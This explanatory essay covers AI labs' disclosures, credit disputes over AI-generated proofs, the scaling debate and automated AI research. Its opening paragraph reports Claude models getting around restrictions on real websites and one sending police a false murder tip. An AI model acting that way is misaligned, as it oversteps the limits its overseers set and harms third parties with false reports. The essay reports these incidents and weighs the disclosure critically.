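On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a more embarrassing account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases it had found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet.

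A company has little reason to invent unflattering findings about itself, so readers can give them more weight than a high benchmark score. Its reasons for publishing them may still be mixed. Candour helps a company's reputation, and the website owners might have discovered the incidents from their own records anyway. The company also controlled when the public heard about the false tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Readers cannot tell from an unflattering disclosure how many similar findings the company left out.

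### Who gets credit for a proof?

Mathematicians have unusually clear rules about credit, and AI companies did not follow all of them when they began to solve famous problems in 2026. In May, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, pointed out that an OpenAI proof did not credit very similar ideas in earlier papers. She told Scientific American that a person who knew those papers and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

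In August, OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. OpenAI staff prepared the manuscripts, took responsibility for their correctness, and translated the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

A larger dispute followed on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. An unreleased OpenAI model had proved that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The proof settled one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution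 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Tristan Buckmaster, an NYU professor, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and its agents had a proof about 88 hours after they started.

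Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training. Buckmaster was also unhappy that OpenAI, which had offered to let him write a paper about its result, would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

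OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it became public. It had offered to release the results at the same time and to acknowledge that the pair were first, and it said the proofs differed significantly. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, according to the statement quoted by Willison.

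OpenAI admits that rumours about other people's progress prompted its effort, as the dates show, but there is no proof in the dates that it copied anything. Only OpenAI has the training data and the agents' records that outsiders would need to settle that question. One of the two mathematicians also worked for a frontier lab, so this was partly a dispute between competing companies.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in a passage that Willison posted the following day that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the people working on it have finished. He worried that mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Academic research would then become less open even if no company ever misused a draft.

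### The argument over mass-produced proofs

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that companies were using problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. They also argued that hurried announcements left no time to explain new methods or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week.

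Not all mathematicians agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. He considers a computer-checked proof useful even before anyone understands it.

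M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticised the declaration from inside academia. He wrote that universities have for decades rewarded researchers for producing papers, so it would be odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers also declined to sign.

OpenAI, which by then had more than 100 further results, asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Gowers and Wood were among its nine members, as was Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stressed that members received no money from the companies and remained free to criticise them.

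AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks the labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It then explains how to publish the results if the labs continue. A week later, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. The table compares AGMAI's main requests with what OpenAI did, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

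| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Testing continues. OpenAI says it needs the tests to develop tools for scientists |
| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and is looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten results have both |
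| Give the time taken and cost of each result | OpenAI gives estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours for the average result |
| Have a computer check the proofs, as far as possible | 42% have a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promises more |
| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve | The model attempted about 4,000 problems |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, through independent non-profits | OpenAI promises to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

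OpenAI therefore followed much of the technical advice but rejected the first request. It also published enough to estimate a success rate, which is about 9% (372 ÷ 4,000) if every released result counts. Leech and colleagues note that only 63% of the results are full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%; the rest include special cases. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%, so figures on failed attempts can change how impressive a result looks.

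In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a retired NYU professor and long-standing critic of language models, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the model's failure rate, design or training. He was writing in haste the day after the release, and the count of attempted problems partly addresses his first complaint, but the other two remain valid. Without those details, he argued, nobody can tell whether the model has become better at reasoning in general or only at mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

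The harshest response was the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Two weeks later, a summit of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry came to a very different view. Its report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends lasting partnerships with companies, guided by mathematicians, and changes to how universities reward research.

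OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This brings OpenAI closer to the academics' view that a correct proof is only the start of the work, but it leaves much of the rest to people outside the company.

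Even if OpenAI published every prompt, the disagreement over understanding proofs would remain. The traditional rule, which AGMAI wants to keep where possible, is that an author should both understand a proof and vouch for it. Lean can verify that a proof is correct even if no one understands it. Nguyen regards such a proof as a new tool, while the medallists fear that large numbers of them will use up the problems that students learn to think by solving.

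### A disputed discovery in biology

Biologists had a similar dispute with Anthropic. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

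Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, and he did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

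If Anthropic's reply is accurate, the two groups may have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do. The Copenhagen researchers would still have a claim to have found it first, which dated drafts and laboratory records could support. To show how much of the work Claude did by itself, Anthropic would have to publish its instructions to the agents and explain how it chose where to search. AGMAI asks mathematical labs for this kind of record, and biologists could ask for the same.

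Anthropic flatly denied training on conversations, while OpenAI left open a small possibility that data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions had improved its models. In both cases, academics had used a company's product for unpublished research and then found the company working on the same subject. Academics can protect themselves by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but it may be weaker.

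### When safety justifies secrecy

Whether secrecy makes AI safer depends on what a company withholds. The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a company cannot recall weights after releasing them, and anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards away. The case is also strong for the details of dangerous tests, since a system card can give readers the results they need without including instructions for a weapon.

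Secrecy about training methods is harder to judge. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a better method could add to the danger by helping every lab move faster, including careless ones. But secrecy also protects the company's profits, and outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more. The safety argument would also apply to university researchers, who often publish improvements to training.

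Safety is a poor reason to withhold research on job losses or a model's failures. One exception is a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. Security researchers usually tell the developer about such a flaw first and publish after a set period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the developer time to fix the flaw and prevents the developer from hiding it indefinitely.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Within four days of its October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Outsiders could check those proofs because OpenAI had published them, but they can't check an unpublished safety test. If labs keep their best research models for their own use, as some researchers expect, system cards for released models will also reveal less about what the labs can do.

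Companies can share sensitive information with a few outsiders without publishing it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards on its own premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors may publish. A company that withholds information only for safety should be willing to show it to vetted assessors, so a refusal would suggest another motive. Such access helps university researchers who want to repeat the work or build on it much less, because they still cannot see the methods.

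## Why did researchers disagree about scaling, and who was right?

AI researchers have argued for years about how much scaling can achieve, and people often confuse two claims in that argument. The modest claim is that general methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. The ambitious claim is that existing methods would solve nearly every problem if made large enough. Richard Sutton wrote the best-known defence of scaling, but he holds only the modest claim and founded a company on the view that deep learning needs new ideas. By late 2026, enough results had come in to check many of the forecasts on both sides.

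### The case for scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Researchers usually design for the computers they have, and building in human knowledge helps on those machines. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

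Sutton was working at both a university and a company when he wrote the essay. One of his examples was chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching through a huge number of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay, says the two methods that keep succeeding are search, which means trying many possible moves or answers, and learning, which means improving from data or experience.

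A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, provided measurements. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI. His team trained language models of many sizes and found that their error fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew. The trend for compute held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could therefore estimate, before paying to train a large model, how well it would predict text.

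Kaplan's team advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's older Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute.

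*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early stages of training runs, which made large models with short training look better than they were. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Developers now often go far beyond 20, because a small model with long training is cheaper to run for customers.

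### What a scaling law predicts

Hoffmann's team fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They did not publish a full set of values for C4, a large collection of web text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to their C4 results and obtained the values below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss, the model's average error when predicting the next token | The formula's output |
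| N | Number of parameters | Chosen by the developer |
| D | Number of training tokens | Chosen by the developer |
| E | Error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data | 1.87 |
| A | Size of the error due to having too few parameters | 521 |
| α | How quickly that error shrinks as N grows | 0.353 |
| B | Size of the error due to having too little data | 1,488 |
| β | How quickly that error shrinks as D grows | 0.353 |

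E exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word comes after "She opened the". For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives

1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 ≈ 2.56

For one of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 ≈ 2.02

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.56 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, since e^(−2.56) ≈ 0.08, and a loss of 2.02 to about 13%. A perfect model would reach about 15%.

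The larger model needs 70 times the parameters and 70 times the data, and so 4,900 times the compute. Halving the part of the error above E always takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, or roughly 50 times the compute. According to the formula, optimists are right that the improvement is dependable, and sceptics are right that each halving takes about 50 times as much compute as the last.

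The fit is less exact than its decimals make it look. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's team calculated an ideal size of 40 billion parameters with one method and dataset and 73 billion with another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula, fitted to small runs, predicts the loss of larger ones. The formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute between the small and large runs grew. This matters because frontier labs most need predictions for runs far larger than any before.

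A more basic limit is that the formula predicts only a model's error in guessing text, known as its loss. If the loss falls from 2.56 to 2.02, a developer cannot tell from that whether the model can multiply, plan a journey or admit ignorance. Researchers on both sides had to guess which abilities would come with a lower loss, and they disagreed about this.

### The case against relying on scale

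Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to the islanders' messages. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one islander without the other noticing. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

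Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors extended the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the text too much. They also warned that ever-larger models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from unchecked web text. Gebru and another author, Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's ethical AI team, and Gebru lost her job in a dispute with the company over the paper.

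Gary Marcus was more concerned with reliability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that a system that fails unpredictably may be good enough to suggest photo captions but not to drive a car or read a medical scan. He did not expect scaling to remove these failures, because predicting words is a different task from representing facts. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to explicit statements, as a calculator or chess program does. Marcus also had industry experience, having sold an AI start-up to Uber.

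Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, thought that language models lacked essential parts. To plan, he argued, a system needs an internal model of the world with which it can predict the results of its actions. He also gave a mathematical reason for doubt. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

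(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time.

François Chollet, an engineer at Google, objected to how the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so a high score may be weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. To test it, he designed a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule that transforms one grid of coloured squares into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

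Of these critics, Gebru, Mitchell, LeCun and Chollet worked for large technology companies or had recently left them, so much of the case against industry's main strategy came from within industry.

### What language researchers thought in 2022

Few researchers believed the ambitious claim even when scaling was most fashionable. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can work with human language, in May and June 2022. It analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues since 2019. About 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

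Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would solve "any important real-world problem" in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, which was the largest gap between belief and prediction in the survey. Similarly, 72% thought that the field focused too much on scale, while the average guess was 58%.

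Researchers who doubted scaling thus thought they made up about half the field, when they were a large majority. Some may have argued against a consensus that did not exist. Announcements from a few companies dominated discussion at the time. These announcements spread quickly on Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey.

About half of respondents (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and respondents predicted this share almost exactly. The share rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some respondents may have disagreed only about what the word means.

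The sectors differed most on subjects other than scaling. In academia 82% thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% in industry. Academics were also keener to borrow ideas from other sciences, by 85% to 68%. Neither question about scale is among the ten strongest correlations that the survey report lists between respondents' backgrounds and their answers, so the correlation between sector and belief in scaling can be no stronger than the weakest on the list, 0.19. By a rough calculation, that would still allow a gap such as 30% in industry against 13% in academia, but most people in both sectors would have rejected the ambitious claim.

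Even so, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, a term the survey also left undefined.

### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities improve abruptly as models grow, even if the loss falls smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and scores then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. The team included researchers from Google, DeepMind and Stanford.

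Enthusiasts and people worried about safety could both use emergence to support their case, because it meant the next model might acquire abilities nobody had planned.

Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, it has probability p^10 of getting the whole answer right.

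| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully correct | 100-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per token rises modestly, from 0.90 to 0.99, success on a ten-token answer rises from 0.35 to 0.90. On a 100-token answer, a model seems to have no ability until its accuracy per token is almost perfect.

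The Stanford team supported this explanation with several tests. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for each correct digit in arithmetic, the sudden jump became a gradual rise. With more test questions, they found that even small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

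Their result explains much of the surprise, but the jumps still matter. A customer who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits right. Wei made a similar argument in reply, and added that some tasks still showed a jump under more lenient scoring. A developer who tracks accuracy per step can anticipate an ability only if she already knows which ability to look for and how many steps it takes.

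### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's puzzles gave one of the clearest tests of scaling. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, solved about 5% in 2024. Those results supported his doubts. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing power to generate its answers.

OpenAI had changed the training method as well as the model's size. It had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so the model could try one approach and switch to another if the first failed. People who had predicted that no language model would solve the puzzles were wrong, but those who had predicted only that larger models trained in the old way would fail had been right for four years.

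The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, responded with harder tests. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3% on the second version. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places a system in small video games without telling it the rules or the goal. At launch, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. The harness is the software that passes each game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The model's parameters were identical, so the extra 37 points came entirely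 from the change of harness.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before. All the winning programs run offline, without using a frontier lab's servers. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. Marcus and Chollet had long recommended ideas of this kind, although the winners may well have started from open-weight models that companies had trained at scale.

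### What the mathematical proofs settled

In 2022, Lance Fortnow, a computer science professor, wrote that machine learning seemed unable to add up a long list of numbers, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs themselves within five years.

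The most famous example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement.

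These results showed that language models can do more than rearrange what people have written. Aaronson (2026) made this point with an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models.

The mathematical results do less damage to Bender's argument about meaning. A Lean proof consists entirely of symbols. A computer can check one without knowing what a prime number is, and a model might produce one in the same way. But the octopus in the thought experiment was supposed to fail when it faced something new, and models can now solve new mathematical problems. Anyone who still thinks the models understand nothing must accept that they can do a great deal without understanding, at least where symbols are enough.

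LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors is also less convincing now. If Claude had made one fatal error per million lines of Lean and had been unable to correct any, its chance of completing 17.4 million lines would have been e^(−17.4), or about 3 in 100 million. Claude succeeded because Lean rejects a faulty step and Claude can then try again. LeCun's formula holds only for a system that cannot detect its mistakes. His wider claim, that language models cannot plan well in the physical world, is about abilities that writing a proof does not test.

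In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the proof was amazing but disputed its significance. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The system also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not transfer to much else.

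Sutton had used the same chess match as evidence for the opposite conclusion. They can both cite it because they mean different things by "general". Deep Blue could only play chess, but search, the method behind it, later helped computers master Go and look for proofs.

Marcus's point about human guidance is weaker, because OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September with far less help from mathematicians. His point about checking is much stronger. Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted so far, while several without one had. Much of the reliability evidently comes from the checker. In law or medicine, no program can certify an answer, so users have to rely on the model's own accuracy or on a human expert.

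The title of Marcus's 2022 essay predicted that deep learning would hit a wall, and it did not. His proposed remedy, a hybrid of neural and symbolic systems, has done better, since neural networks now write proofs for a symbolic checker. That checker, Lean, also came from both sectors. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Lean to a Microsoft project that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 to prove computer code correct, and describes how teams of volunteers later translated major proofs into it.

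### How much of the progress came from scale?

Nobody outside the labs can say who was right, because developers changed several things at once between GPT-3 and the models of late 2026. They increased the size of training runs, but they also improved the data, added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, gave models more time to reason and connected them to tools. Some systems now divide a problem among thousands of agents.

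Larger initial training runs, the older meaning of scaling, were probably not the main cause of the latest gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently took far less compute to train than Grok 4, a weaker model from 2025, though the best of them may be exceptions.

To isolate the effect of scale, a lab would have to train small and large versions of a model with the same methods and test them with the same harness. Doing this with both 2020 and 2026 methods would show how much scale and methods each contribute. Even then, the answer might not be a simple percentage, because some improvements work well only in large models.

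The newer methods also use a great deal of compute. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and trying thousands of possible proofs is a form of search, so Sutton's modest claim has held up well. The ambitious claim is harder to judge because developers changed the techniques of 2022 as well as scaling them up. Among language researchers, 83% thought those techniques would not be enough, and 76% of AAAI respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but neither view has been directly tested. These researchers may have been right about the approaches and still have expected much slower progress than followed.

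### Two professors and the P versus NP problem

Even experts who agree on what AI has achieved can draw opposite conclusions from it. Fortnow and the University of Texas at Austin's Scott Aaronson both study computational complexity, the theory of how much work a problem requires. Its central question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

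In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, which are both calculated from a square table of numbers. To find the permanent, you multiply one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products. Those signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly.

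Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no such shortcut for a method that only adds and multiplies. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the number of steps for a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Any power of n, such as n^5, can be written as 2^(5 × log n), and this expression eventually overtakes all of them. Fortnow called the proof the most important result of the year in his field.

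Another result that week impressed Aaronson even more. OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^(9/4), and that no method can do fundamentally better. Proving that no faster method exists is very hard because the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

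Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated a long-standing prediction about proving P ≠ NP: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network with every possible setting of its parameters. Fortnow thinks the field has no good approach to this. He compared pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

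A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He argued that anyone sure AI will fail should be equally sure that people would have failed over several hundred years. He pointed to the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it had also seemed hopeless, because a proof must rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually succeeded with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

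Fortnow argues from the lack of any known route to a proof. In 2022 he also saw no route to AI-written proofs, which shows the weakness of such arguments. Aaronson is extrapolating from a few extraordinary weeks. The new results cover restricted kinds of calculation, but a general algorithm can do much more with its data than add and multiply. Extending the results to general algorithms might be a short step, or it might need an idea that nobody has had.

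Fortnow and Aaronson are both academics, so the difference between universities and companies does not explain their disagreement. Aaronson worked on safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, but that probably does not explain why he was more optimistic. Two years after leaving, he wrote that he felt this way "for the first time ever", and he gave as his reasons proofs that Fortnow had also read.

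## Will AI soon do AI research itself?

If AI can find proofs that experts thought were decades away, it may also be able to find better ways to build AI. In automated AI research, AI systems choose the experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. Academics and company researchers in general give similar answers to most survey questions, but in interviews on this subject, academics and frontier-lab staff differed clearly.

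### The feedback-loop argument

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in the 1960s. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In the modern version, a lab trains a model that can do its researchers' jobs and runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies discover better training methods, the lab uses these to train a stronger model, and copies of that model make the next discoveries faster.

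Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes a year, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings, in years, is

1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take about 4.5 years if q is 0.8, ten years if q is 1, and about 33 years if q is 1.25. At 0.8, no number of doublings takes more than five years. Better AI researchers lower q, while q rises as easy ideas run out. Nobody knows its value, and physical limits would eventually end the process whatever it was. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, is among the critics who expect diminishing returns to prevent an explosion.

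### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two groups. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two leading machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

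The team counted xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs. It asked participants whether they saw a fairly clear path to AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building frontier models.

| Group | People | Views of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier-lab staff | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Former frontier-lab staff | 4 | Mixed |
| Academics | 9 | Spread widely, with several seeing major obstacles |
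| Other companies and non-profits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

The three participants from other companies were two scientists at large technology firms and a start-up founder. On this question they agreed more with the academics than with the participants from frontier labs, as one would expect from the surveys.

Seventeen participants described AI first speeding up programmers, then handling parts of a project under human direction, and finally running whole research cycles. Participants largely agreed about the early stages but disagreed about the last. One lab researcher thought a model that was excellent at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at machine-learning research. A Stanford doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

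Unlike the academics who were doubtful, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The professor described AI research as an enormous search through design choices, which a computer with enough power could carry out.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants argued that it would make other dangers worse by speeding up the development of all AI abilities. In 17, they feared that regulators and other institutions would fall behind. The less worried participants were largely academics, and most of them still thought automation was possible.

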